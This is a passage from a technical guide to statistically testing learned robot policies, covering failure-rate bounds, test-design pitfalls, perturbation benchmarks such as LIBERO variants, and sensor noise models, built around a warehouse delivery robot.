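The evidence for release 3.2 does not carry over to release 3.3. Retraining the network, even with the same code and data, produces a new policy with no test episodes of its own.

### Testing many conditions

An overall bound doesn't hold separately for each condition. If 80 of the robot's 1,000 deliveries were on damp floors and none ended in a collision, those 80 support a collision rate of at most 3.7% on damp floors. Any claim about damp floors would need to be based on episodes run on them.

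Testing several conditions separately gives the tester more chances to be wrong. Suppose a company tests a robot on ten floor types, with 299 episodes each, and approves it for each floor on which it never fails. If the true failure probability is just over 1% on all ten, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a wrong approval by the number of conditions. Each floor then needs 528 failure-free episodes instead of 299, and the chance of any wrong approval stays below 5%. If the company would approve the robot only when all ten floors pass, it needs no correction, because an unsafe floor has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of a wrong approval is also at most 5%.

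The problem grows quickly in comparisons of methods. Abuelsamen gives the example of 12 methods measured in seven ways, which makes 84 intervals. At 95% confidence, about four of them would miss the true value by chance.

### Stopping early

The bounds above also assume that the tester fixed the number of episodes in advance. Suppose the company plans 2,995 deliveries, sees one collision, and extends the test to 4,742, the number it would have needed if it had planned to allow one collision. A robot exactly at the 0.1% limit would pass the original test 5% of the time. The extension gives the robot a second chance to pass, which raises its chance of passing overall to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more. Vincent and colleagues say their bounds are invalid if the tester keeps running trials until enough of them succeed.

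Sequential tests let a tester check results as they arrive, using stricter limits at each look to keep the total chance of a wrong conclusion at 5%. *Physical AI* describes one that compares imitation-learning policies in 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer trials than other methods of equal accuracy. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing from success and failure to more general scores. According to Abuelsamen, a difference that takes 80 trials to establish with success or failure can take only 18 with a continuous progress score. Such scores help compare how well policies do a task, but they don't reduce the number of deliveries needed to bound the rate of rare collisions, because a delivery robot's progress can be perfect until it hits someone.

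### Choosing the best checkpoint

During training, engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and often release the one with the best test score. That score tends to overstate how well the checkpoint performs, because picking the highest of several scores favors checkpoints that got lucky in testing.

Suppose the company has 20 checkpoints, each with a true failure probability of 0.3%, and tests each in 1,000 episodes. A single checkpoint has a 5% chance of a perfect record. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 has a perfect record is 64%. Reporting only that checkpoint's 1,000 successes would make the 0.3% bound look reliable, even though choosing the best of 20 checkpoints this way gives a misleading result most of the time. The company can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and then testing it once on new ones.

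### Comparing two policies

A tester needs about 356 independent trials of each policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one, according to *Physical AI*. That many trials gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of reporting one when the policies are equal. With 20 trials each, the expected difference is two successes.

Testing both policies from the same starts can reduce the number of episodes needed. The tester counts the starts on which only one policy succeeds. If that happens on 30% of starts, Abuelsamen's formula gives about 233 pairs of episodes for the same comparison. The reduction depends on how often the policies agree, and matching doesn't reduce the number at all if their results on the same start are unrelated.

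Few studies of real robots approach these numbers. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action policies, reviewed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested such policies on real robots. They typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported a confidence interval or a paired test. Abuelsamen examined 113 papers on learned control of robot hands and found trial counts in only 70, though the survey may have missed some. Among the 39 that gave a number per task or condition for real robots, the most common number was 10.

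Simulation makes large samples practical, but it has not solved the problem. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited claims that a new policy had beaten the previous best score on a simulated benchmark. Most papers publish only average scores, which do not show whether two policies failed from the same starting conditions. The researchers therefore calculated how large the gap between two averages must be to be statistically significant under every possible pattern of individual results.

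| Benchmark | Claimed improvements that are provably significant |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

The remaining claims may still be true. Some might show a significant difference if the researchers published the individual results. The shares are higher for RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 partly because few results exist for them, which leaves larger gaps between scores. Jiang and colleagues also trained a small network to see whether it could match the best LIBERO scores, and reported whichever of several checkpoints scored best on the test suite. Its scores of up to 100% therefore have the selection bias described above, although the bias is probably too small to explain how close the network came to the best scores.

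### The miles needed to show that a car is safe

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, a company would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

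A test with no deaths requires the fewest miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Less severe events are more common, so testing for them takes far less driving. For reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the required distance with no injuries is about 3.9 million miles.

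The calculation assumes that the car stays the same, but over 12.5 years a company would update the software many times, and after each update the earlier miles might no longer count. The delivery robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. To show that at most one in a million deliveries causes an injury, the company would need 3 million deliveries without an injury, or about eight years of work at 1,000 a day. Simulation can produce episodes faster, and deliberately sampling dangerous conditions can reduce the number needed, but both add assumptions that the company has to check.

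### The distribution behind the bound

However many episodes a bound rests on, it holds only for the conditions that the tester sampled.

*RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in all 500 episodes of LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks with different objects. If the episodes were independent, the upper bound on its failure probability was 0.6%. The same network then failed in 418 (16.6%) of 2,518 variants of these tasks, which had changes such as reworded instructions. The bound was still valid, but only for the original tasks. The 16.6% doesn't estimate the failure rate in real use either, because the mix of changes doesn't represent any particular workplace.

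Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of drawing a new sample of test episodes separately from the effect of changing the distribution they come from. They used CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm attempts chains of five tasks and the standard test always places the blocks in the same positions. Drawing new task sequences from the official generator changed the average number of completed tasks by at most 0.11. Drawing new block positions from the range used in training lowered one policy's average from 4.17 to 3.14. Running more episodes of the standard test would have made the 4.17 estimate more precise but would not have revealed this drop.

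A change that looks minor to a person can matter just as much on real hardware. Vincent and colleagues trained a robot arm to pour ice from a red cup and tested it with other objects on the table. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials when none of those objects was red, which supports a success rate of at least 64% at 95% confidence. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50.

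## Varying the environment

A claim about a whole operational domain needs tests throughout that domain, so the tester has to choose which environment factors to vary, how far, and in which combinations.

### Factors, ranges and levels

The first list of factors comes from hazard analysis, and most of their ranges come from the operational domain. A plan for the delivery robot might use six factors with four levels each, starting with the nominal level.

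| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Friction coefficient of the floor | 0.8, 0.65, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Load | 0, 15, 30, 40 kg |
| Lighting | 500, 300, 150, 50 lux |
| Aisle width | 3.0, 2.5, 2.1, 1.8 m |
| Walking speed of people nearby | 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.0 m/s |
| Camera tilt away from its calibrated angle | 0, 1, 2, 3 degrees |

The claim for release 3.2 gives no range for lighting or camera tilt, although lighting was a factor in the analysis of the brake. Without a lighting range, it would be unclear whether a collision at 50 lux contradicted the claim or fell outside it. The company therefore has to add both factors to the domain before testing.

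The levels should include both ends of each range and some points in between. A robot that is stable when empty and when carrying 40 kg could still sway badly at 15 kg if that weight makes its suspension resonate with bumps in the floor. Testing slightly beyond the domain also helps. A collision at a friction coefficient of 0.3 does not count against the claim, but it shows the company that little margin is left if a floor is more slippery than recorded.

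### Test designs

Six factors with four levels give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. The table compares five ways of choosing among them.

| Design | How it chooses combinations | Combinations tested | Pairs of levels included, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | The nominal setting, then each other level on its own | 19 | 105 |
| Random sampling | A random level for every factor | 20 | About 174 |
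| Latin hypercube | Random, but with every part of each range used equally often | 20 | About 194 |
| Covering array | Every pair of levels at least once | About 20 | 240 |
| Full grid | Everything | 4,096 | 240 |

The last column counts pairs of levels from different factors, such as damp floor with dim light. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six factors, and each choice gives 16 pairs, for a total of 240. One-at-a-time testing misses all 135 pairs in which both levels differ from the nominal ones. The figures for random sampling and the Latin hypercube are averages for 20 episodes with equally likely levels, but testers can run any number of episodes with either design. Random sampling would need about 130 episodes for a 95% chance of including every pair.

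A covering array needs few episodes because each one tests 15 pairs at once. Covering all 240 pairs takes at least 240 ÷ 15 = 16 episodes, and with six factors it takes a few more because some pairs have to repeat. An array of 64 episodes can include every combination of three levels. When an episode fails, however, the tester has to find out which of its changes caused the failure, usually by undoing them one by one. An episode can also pass by luck. If a pair of changes causes a collision 30% of the time, one episode has a 70% chance of missing it, so each combination needs to be tested more than once.

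Latin hypercube sampling suits factors that vary continuously. For 20 episodes, the tester divides the friction range from 0.4 to 0.8 into 20 slices of 0.02 and divides the range of every other factor into 20 slices too. The tester then combines the slices at random, using each one exactly once. This avoids the clusters and gaps that purely random draws leave in each factor's range, but it does not guarantee that any particular pair of values from two factors will be tested together.

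The right design depends on the claim. To show a failure probability of at most 1% separately in every cell of the grid, the company would need 299 failure-free episodes in each, or about 1.2 million in total. To show the same limit for the domain as a whole, 299 failure-free episodes are enough, however many factors there are, if the tester draws conditions at random with their deployment probabilities. Covering arrays and grids contain more unusual combinations than real use does, so their raw pass rates do not estimate the failure probability. It is sensible to run a covering array first, fix any failures, and then draw new random episodes to support the claim.

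### Two changes that pass separately and fail together

Suppose a person steps out in front of the delivery robot and stands still. The robot is travelling at 2 m/s, reacts after 0.15 seconds and then brakes as hard as the floor allows. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The robot needs 0.55 m on a dry floor (μ = 0.8) and 0.81 m on a damp one (μ = 0.4). Suppose also that it detects the person at 1.0 m in bright light and at 0.7 m in dim light.

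| | Dry floor | Damp floor |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light | Stops 0.45 m away | Stops 0.19 m away |
| Dim light | Stops 0.15 m away | Hits the person |

Testing one change at a time covers only the three safe cells, so it records no collision. The fourth cell fails because both changes reduce the same 0.45 m margin. A damp floor reduces it by 0.25 m and dim light by 0.30 m, for a total of 0.55 m. A tester who recorded the remaining distance in the three passing tests, as well as the pass or fail, could have predicted the collision.

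Such predictions work only when the effects are additive. In the J-turn study, changing the steering later helped at one speed and prevented the manoeuvre at another, so the effect at one speed would not have predicted the effect at the other.

### Changing the LIBERO tasks

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Its four suites, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard test uses the same tasks as training and moves the objects so little that a person can't see the difference.

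Zhou and colleagues tested three vision-language-action policies with larger changes to the objects, their starting positions, the instructions, the task and the surroundings. The policies had scored above 90% on the standard test, but nearly all of that success disappeared when the objects moved or the task changed slightly. One policy, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal suite with moved objects, while the other two never did. When the researchers moved objects progressively farther, the success rates of those two policies fell to zero once an object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5's fell to zero at about 0.4.

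In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven factors and tested ten policies. They began with 14,000 altered tasks, removed those that all or most of their models could solve, balanced the rest across types of change, and kept 10,030. The policy from *RoboSeed*, which had succeeded in all 500 episodes on the original Object suite, had a failure rate of 16.6% on the altered tasks it attempted from this set. This was about 28 times the upper bound on its failure rate from the original tasks.

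The results for all four suites show which changes caused the failures. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the policies that Fei and colleagues tested, had a similar pattern.

| Factor | Examples of the changes | RoboSeed's policy | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged tasks | | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, shadows | 94.9% | 88.7% |
| Background | New wall and table textures | 94.1% | 93.3% |
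| Image noise | Blur, fog | 90.2% | 75.8% |
| Instruction | Longer or indirect wording | 83.9% | 79.5% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, moved target | 79.1% | 74.2% |
| Camera | Moved around the scene, up to twice as far away | 65.7% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | Shifted joints | 60.8% | 31.9% |
| All altered tasks | | 80.0% | 69.6% |

These averages underestimate performance on the original pool of changes because Fei and colleagues removed easy tasks. If RoboSeed's policy had solved all 3,970 removed tasks, its average would have been 85.7%. RoboSeed also ran each altered task only once, so a failure doesn't show whether the policy always fails on that task. Its logs, however, contained two results for 101 of the tasks, and for three of them one run succeeded and the other failed.

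Rewording the instruction had little effect because the policies were barely using it. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as before. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and in many runs the arm picked up the object from the original task. Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they replaced the instruction with random letters, and when they removed the target, the arm closed on empty space. A test plan therefore needs some changes that ought to alter the robot's behaviour. For the delivery robot, the tester could keep the scene the same, change the station number and check that the robot goes somewhere else.

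### Changes before and during an episode

A static change, such as a damp floor, is in place before the episode starts and stays fixed. A runtime change happens while the policy is working, as when a pallet falls into the aisle ahead of the robot. Runtime changes are a separate test because the policy has already acted on the earlier situation. Many policies also output several actions at once and carry them out before using a new camera image, so they may briefly continue with actions chosen before the change.

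The tester should trigger the change when the task reaches a given stage, such as the robot's first approach to an object. If the change happens at a fixed time, a fast policy may already have finished the step it was meant to disrupt.

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of changing the environment partway through an episode, using 8,000 pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair have the same start and the same actions up to a certain point. Then something changes in one of them, such as the target moving, the camera shifting or an obstacle appearing. All 14 policies did worse with the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points.

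The matched pairs also show failures that the average drops hide. SmolVLA, a small policy, had the smallest drop, 11.0 points, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of the unchanged episodes and lost 56.1% of those successes. MolmoAct2 started at 80.3% and dropped 13.4 points. It lost 1,336 successes and gained 264 in episodes that had failed without the change, so the net drop understates how often the change turned a success into a failure.

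Testing a policy on changes made before an episode starts (static changes) does not substitute for testing it on changes made during the episode (runtime changes). In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a policy called LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the place to put the object was moved before the start, but in only 29.2% when it was moved partway through. With camera changes, the policy did worse on static changes (6.3%) than on runtime ones (60.8%). The runtime camera changes could be brief, and they came after the robot had already done part of the task.

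Using new images more often did not solve the problem. LIBERO-Pro2.0 tested five policies on five runtime changes and varied what fraction of its planned actions each policy carried out before using new images. Average success was 21.6% when policies carried out all the planned actions, 24.1% for half and 19.2% for an eighth. Zhang and colleagues also found that the loss remained at every interval they tried.

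### Results from LIBERO-Pro2.0

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 policies under 22 static and 20 runtime changes. It sorts the changes into six groups:

- **Condition:** positions and shapes of the objects and of the places to put them.
- **Environment:** clutter, appearance and, during an episode, camera movement.
- **Observation:** the images and other data that reach the policy.
- **Execution:** the timing and delivery of actions.
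- **Robot:** starting pose, calibration and failed grasps.
- **Language:** the wording of the instruction.

It never varies friction, mass or damping, so it would not help the warehouse company with damp floors or heavy loads. It simulates dropped objects and displaced joints by suddenly changing their positions, without simulating the forces that would cause those changes.

Success fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points under runtime changes. Static changes lowered it more, by an average of about 32 points across the 17 policies. The table shows five of these policies.

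| Policy | Unchanged | Static average | Lowest static group | Runtime average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 35.7% (observation) | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 2.8% (execution) | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 0.0% (execution) | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% (execution) | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 0.8% (execution) | 73.8% |

The standard score was a poor guide to which policy would cope best with changes to the environment. FastWAM beat π0.5 by 4.5 points on unchanged tasks but lost to it by 10.8 points under static changes and 3.7 under runtime changes. Among the 17 policies, FastWAM ranked second by standard score and about tenth by average score under static changes.

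Averages over many changes also need care because they depend on how many changes of each kind the benchmark includes. Eight of the 22 static changes are in the condition group, while execution and language have only one each. MolmoAct2 has the best static average, at 71.2% against 68.7% for LingBot-VA. If each group counted equally, LingBot-VA would lead 76.0% to 65.6%. Neither weighting is more correct in general. A company would need weights based on its own records, and those might produce another order.

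Results by condition also show failures that an average hides. Under the static execution change, which alters the timing of control, 15 of the 17 policies had success rates of 5% or less. MolmoAct2 failed every episode under this change but still had the highest static average. If that timing problem can occur in use, the failure matters more than the average.

A report should give the result for each condition, the worst result, and an average with stated weights. The worst of many measured results tends to look worse than it is, because noise affects which result ranks worst. The same effect makes the best of many checkpoints look better than it is. The tester can correct for this by measuring the worst condition again on new episodes.

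The LIBERO-Pro2.0 results cover only eight tasks, two from each suite, which is their main weakness. The benchmark's training data excludes these tasks, but the 17 policies may have learned the unmodified versions earlier. Extra episodes on the same eight tasks add limited evidence about other tasks, as with repeated starts. If the correlation between results on the same task were 0.5, even unlimited episodes would be equivalent to only 16 independent ones. The large drops are convincing for these tasks, but small differences in rank may not hold on other tasks.

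### Checking that the altered task can still be done

A failure under altered conditions counts against a policy only if the task was still possible. If a fallen pallet blocks the only aisle to a station, a delivery robot cannot bring its box there, and stopping safely is the correct response. The tester should remove such cases from the delivery score or define success separately for them.

To check whether a task is possible, testers can have a planning program with full knowledge of the scene look for a route, drive the robot themselves by remote control, or have another policy attempt the task. One success under the same rules as the policy being tested proves that the task is possible, but repeated failure doesn't prove it impossible, since it might just be hard.

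In the braking example, a policy that drove at 1.5 m/s would need 0.51 m to stop on the damp floor. It would therefore avoid the person even in dim light, so the collision at 2 m/s is a fault of the policy.

Zhang and colleagues checked their altered scenes for collisions, visibility and reach before testing any policy. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* checked 1,648 altered tasks in six rounds. In each round, the researchers ran π0.5 twice on every task, watched the videos and corrected the faults they found. The six rounds produced 19,776 runs and more than 82 hours of video.

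Test results can also show whether a changed task is still possible. When LIBERO-Pro2.0 placed a static obstacle in the robot's path on the Object suite, 16 of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 18.3% of episodes. LingBot-VA succeeded in every episode, so the task was possible and the low scores were due to the other policies.

Combined changes need their own check, because two changes that each leave a task possible may together make it impossible. LIBERO-Pro2.0 tested five policies on combinations and concluded that robustness to single changes does not reliably carry over to several at once. Its clearest example combines a tighter, shifted opening with a new object colour. The five policies succeeded in 69.6% to 87.5% of trials with only the opening changed and 86.7% to 99.2% with only the colour changed, but in 9.2% to 12.9% with both changed.

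Five very different policies all scored suspiciously close to 12.5%, the score a policy would get by always completing one of the eight tasks and never any other. Two other combinations involving the altered opening produced nearly the same scores. A fault in the combined scenes would explain this at least as well as a weakness shared by all five policies, and the six rounds of review covered only the single changes, not the combinations.

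Another result suggests the opposite fault, that a combined test was easier than intended. An object blocking the place to put things down reduced success to between 15.3% and 21.4%. When the researchers also suddenly shifted the robot's joints, success was 60.0% to 80.8%, close to the results for the joint shift alone. In the combined test, the blocking object may often have failed to appear or stay in place. Before these combinations can support a conclusion about the policies, they need a proof that the task is possible and a check that both changes took effect.

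Fei and colleagues provide better evidence that changes interact. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs drawn from six types of change, with 2,000 trials for each pair. Let s₀₀ be the success rate without changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is a covariance, and it is negative exactly when

s₁₁ < s₁₀ × s₀₁ / s₀₀

The right-hand side is the success rate to expect if each change removed the same share of successes whether or not the other was present. With success rates of 97.1% for unchanged tasks, 59.7% for a moved camera and 37.2% for a new starting pose, the expected rate with both changes is 22.9%. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values, so pairs of changes lowered success more than this rule predicts.

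### Training on the tested changes

Engineers can respond to these failures by adding the altered conditions to the training data. Whether that helps depends on how similar the later test is to the new data.

Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under altered conditions. Its success rate on their benchmark was 79.5%, compared with 67.9% for a version trained on the four ordinary suites together. With changed camera positions, the rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the camera angles in training differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees. With changes to the robot's starting pose, which the training data did not include, the rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

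*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested a policy tuned on LIBERO-Plus data and found almost no benefit from the tuning. Under static changes, the tuned policy averaged 59.2%, compared with 58.9% for the standard OpenVLA-OFT and 59.3% for the version trained on the four ordinary suites. Under runtime changes it averaged 63.8%, slightly below the other two. Even the large improvement with moved cameras disappeared. When LIBERO-Pro2.0 changed the camera positions before the episode started, the tuned policy succeeded in about 10% of episodes, and the version trained on the ordinary suites in about 14%. This may be because these changes can include errors in the alignment between two cameras, whereas Fei and colleagues moved only the camera that views the whole scene.

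LIBERO-Pro2.0 also reports that tuning π0.5 on 800 demonstrations under altered conditions and 800 under ordinary ones raised its average success under five kinds of change from 47.9% to 70.1%. The tasks used for testing were left out of this training.

| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Robot's state | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Camera calibration | 8.1% | 20.8% |
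| Position of the object | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Position of the place to put it | 71.0% | 73.2% |

Obstacles account for most of the improvement. Under the other four kinds of change, performance improved by an average of only 8.7 points. Because the baseline is the original π0.5, the comparison does not separate the effect of the altered conditions from that of extra training. It shows that a policy can apply what it learned about a kind of change to new tasks, but it does not test whether the policy copes better with kinds of change that were missing from its training.

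To learn how a policy handles unfamiliar changes, testers have to keep some kinds of change out of training. If a delivery robot trains on damp floors and in dim light, testing it on other damp floors gives useful evidence about how it handles damp floors. To see how it handles unfamiliar changes, testers need conditions it didn't train on, such as a sloping aisle or a tilted camera. Once engineers use failures in these tests to improve the policy, they need new kinds of change for the next test.

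### Are the severity levels arbitrary?

A tester can make almost any policy look fragile by choosing large enough changes, or robust by choosing small ones. The LIBERO studies partly support this objection. Zhang and colleagues used two settings for each type of change, such as two camera shifts. For every policy, success rates differed by 12.2 points or more between the two settings of at least one type of change, and for one policy the difference reached 36.4 points. A reported drop of 20 points could therefore become much larger or smaller with a different setting.

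Comparisons between factors have the same problem. Both OpenVLA-OFT and RoboSeed's policy did worse with moved cameras than with new lighting, but doubling the camera's distance and changing a lamp's colour can't be measured on a common scale. Fei and colleagues describe their changes as modest, yet doubling the camera's distance is a large change for a robot on a fixed mount.

They also sorted the altered tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four reference policies solved each one, from level 1 (all four) to level 5 (none). The levels are useful for finding hard cases, but they do not measure how much a task was altered. The reference policies' success rates fall from 100% at level 1 to 0% at level 5 by definition, so this decline is not a finding. A level 5 task might also be impossible.

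The objection is weaker when the levels have physical units and come from the place where the robot will work. The company can measure friction on its own floors and test at and slightly below the lowest value it expects. It can then report the friction at which collisions begin, much as Zhou and colleagues reported the displacement at which success fell to zero. Readers can compare that threshold with the friction of their own warehouse floors. Some factors, such as wall textures or the wording of an instruction, have no natural scale. For these, the tester can sample real examples from the workplace and avoid ranking these factors against those measured in other units.

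A policy can get worse without crossing the threshold for failure, even when that threshold is well chosen. Hao's policies with the proximity penalty kept the same success rate as the pillars grew from 30 to 40 mm in radius, although the arm must have passed about 10 mm closer to them. The delivery robot's stopping distance from the person fell from 0.45 m to 0.15 m in dim light without a failed test. Testers should therefore also report measurements from the successful episodes in each condition, such as the smallest distance to a person, the hardest braking and the time taken.

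## Choosing noise, delay and fault models

The claim for release 3.2 is limited to distance errors with a standard deviation of at most 3 cm and delays of at most 150 ms between measurement and action. These limits leave much of the test unspecified, because errors with the same standard deviation can last for one reading or a whole delivery, with very different effects. To choose a noise model, the tester has to decide where the error enters the control loop, how it behaves over time and how large it is.

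### Where errors enter the loop

With errors added, the control loop becomes

õₜ = h(sₜ₋d) + eₜ,  ãₜ = π(õₜ) + uₜ,  sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, ãₜ) + wₜ

Here e is the observation error, u the action error, d the delay in time steps, and w a disturbance to the motion, such as a bump in the floor. A wrong value for friction or load changes f itself.

An observation error of 3 cm does harm only through the policy's response, so its effect depends on how sensitive the policy is. An action error or a bump moves the robot directly, but the policy can use the next observation to correct the result. A delay leaves each reading accurate but out of date.

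### Ten models and how to fit them

In the table, x is the true value, y is the value after the error, e = y − x, and z is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Model | Formula | Typical causes | How to fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise | eₜ = σzₜ | Electronic noise, dim light reaching a camera | σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and successive errors should be uncorrelated |
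| Constant bias | eₜ = b for the whole episode | Poor calibration, a tilted camera, a worn wheel | Average error in each run, and its spread over robots and calibrations |
| Random walk | eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + qzₜ | Heading from a gyroscope, position from wheel rotations | The change in error over k steps has variance q²k |
| First-order autoregressive noise | eₜ = φeₜ₋₁ + σ√(1 − φ²)zₜ | Changing light or temperature, filtering inside the sensor | φ is the correlation between successive errors, σ their standard deviation |
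| Dropout | yₜ is missing, zero or the last good value | Lost radio packets, a loose connector, a blocked view | Frequency and length of the gaps |
| Stuck sensor | yₜ = yₛ at all times after a fault at time s | Crashed software, frozen video, a jammed encoder | Runs of identical readings while the machine moves |
| Quantization | yₜ = Δ × round(xₜ/Δ) | Digital converters, encoders that count in steps | Δ is the smallest gap between different readings |
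| Heavy tails | eₜ = c × a draw from Student's t distribution | Reflections from glass or metal, mistaken object matches | Maximum likelihood, with a check against the largest errors |
| Delay | yₜ = xₜ₋d | Camera exposure, computation, radio links, slow motors | Time stamps, or the shift that best aligns commands with the measured response |
| Bounded adversarial noise | −ε ≤ eₜ ≤ ε, with the most harmful value at each step | Tampering, or unknown errors within a known limit | ε is the sensor's guaranteed accuracy, or the largest logged error plus a margin |

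Most of the fits require the true value. For the delivery robot, the company could get it from surveyed floor marks or ceiling cameras and subtract it from the logged readings. A histogram of the resulting errors shows how large they are but not how they change over time. Independent noise, slowly changing noise and a bias that differs between robots can all produce the same histogram, so the tester also has to calculate how strongly errors are correlated over time and compare the average error between runs.

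The logs have to cover enough separate runs. At 20 readings per second, one robot records 72,000 readings in an hour, but they contain only one observation of its calibration error. Logs from dry aisles in daylight are also of little use for estimating errors near wet floors or shiny film wrap. After fitting the model, the tester can generate errors from it and compare them with the errors in logs left out of the fit.

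Some errors hardly show up in short or small samples. If a position estimate is updated 20 times a second and drifts by a random walk with a step of 1 mm, its error has a standard deviation of 1.4 cm after 10 seconds and 11 cm after a 10-minute delivery. Heavy tails are also easy to miss. With Gaussian noise, about 1 reading in 16,000 is off by more than four standard deviations. With a t distribution of the same standard deviation and three degrees of freedom, about 1 in 160 is, or one every eight seconds.

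### Why independent noise is an easy test

Suppose a sensor measures the distance to a shelf with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 m, and the robot averages n = 100 readings. The variance of the average is

(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σₖ₌₁ⁿ⁻¹ (1 − k/n)ρₖ]

where ρₖ is the correlation between errors that are k readings apart. For independent errors, every ρₖ is zero, so the standard deviation of the average is 0.1/√100 = 0.01 m. For autoregressive noise with φ = 0.95, ρₖ is 0.95ᵏ and the bracket equals 31.4. The standard deviation is then about 0.056 m, and the 100 readings are worth only about three independent ones. If all the readings share the same bias, every ρₖ is 1 and averaging doesn't help, so the standard deviation stays at 0.1 m.

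The robot gets much of the benefit of averaging even if its software never calculates an average, because its motion adds up successive errors and opposite errors cancel. Suppose the wheel speed error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s and the policy sends 20 commands per second. Without correction, the standard deviation of the position error after 10 seconds is 0.07 m for independent errors, 0.42 m for autoregressive errors and 1 m for a constant bias.

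An important exception is a policy that relies on differences between readings, which is less affected by a bias than by independent noise. The last column below shows the speed error if the robot calculates speed from two successive distance readings, 0.05 seconds apart.

| Error in distance (standard deviation 0.1 m) | Average of 100 readings | Speed from two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.010 m | 2.8 m/s |
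| Autoregressive, φ = 0.95 | 0.056 m | 0.6 m/s |
| Constant bias | 0.100 m | None |

Independent noise is an easy test of a robot's estimate of its own position, but it can be a hard test of its estimates of how fast things are moving. A test plan therefore needs both persistent and rapidly changing errors.

Real sensors usually have several kinds of error at once. The 3 cm in the delivery robot's claim could consist of a 2 cm calibration error, 2 cm of autoregressive noise and 1 cm of independent noise, because √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3. After averaging 100 readings, the error would be about 2.3 cm, compared with 0.3 cm if all the error were independent. The claim should state these components separately, since a policy could pass every episode with 3 cm of independent noise and still scrape a shelf because of a 2 cm bias.

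### Gaps of equal frequency and different length

The effect of missing readings depends on how long the gaps last, not just on the share of time that the sensor is out. Suppose the delivery robot travels at 2 m/s and its laser loses 1% of its readings. If the losses are scattered, a typical gap is one reading, and the robot travels 0.1 m during it. If they come in runs of 20, it travels 2 m without new data.

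A two-state model can represent both cases. At each step, a working sensor fails with probability p and a failed one recovers with probability r. The sensor is then out for a fraction p/(p + r) of the time, and the average gap lasts 1/r steps. To fit the model, the tester sets r to 1 divided by the average gap length and p to 1 divided by the average working time between gaps.

An early study used this model to vary how long failures lasted while keeping the share of time that sensors were out the same. Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, trained a neural network to choose the green light at a simulated intersection from the lengths of the queues. Failed sensors reported an empty queue. In one condition p was 1% and r was 5%, and in the other both were a tenth as large. Sensors were out about 17% of the time in both, but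 the average failure lasted 20 steps in the first and 200 in the second.

Rodrigues and Azevedo tested a traffic signal controller that used the longest queue among the lanes that shared a green light. They simulated failures of single lane sensors and failures that removed this combined reading. They also trained networks with and without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network as it learns. The table gives the average travel time over 10 runs, with the standard deviation. Without failures, the average was 202 seconds.

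| What failed | Parts switched off in training | Short failures | Long failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane sensors | No | 315 ± 13 s | 259 ± 18 s |
| Single lane sensors | Yes | 222 ± 3 s | 233 ± 8 s |
| Combined reading | No | 355 ± 18 s | 437 ± 53 s |
| Combined reading | Yes | 286 ± 14 s | 281 ± 31 s |

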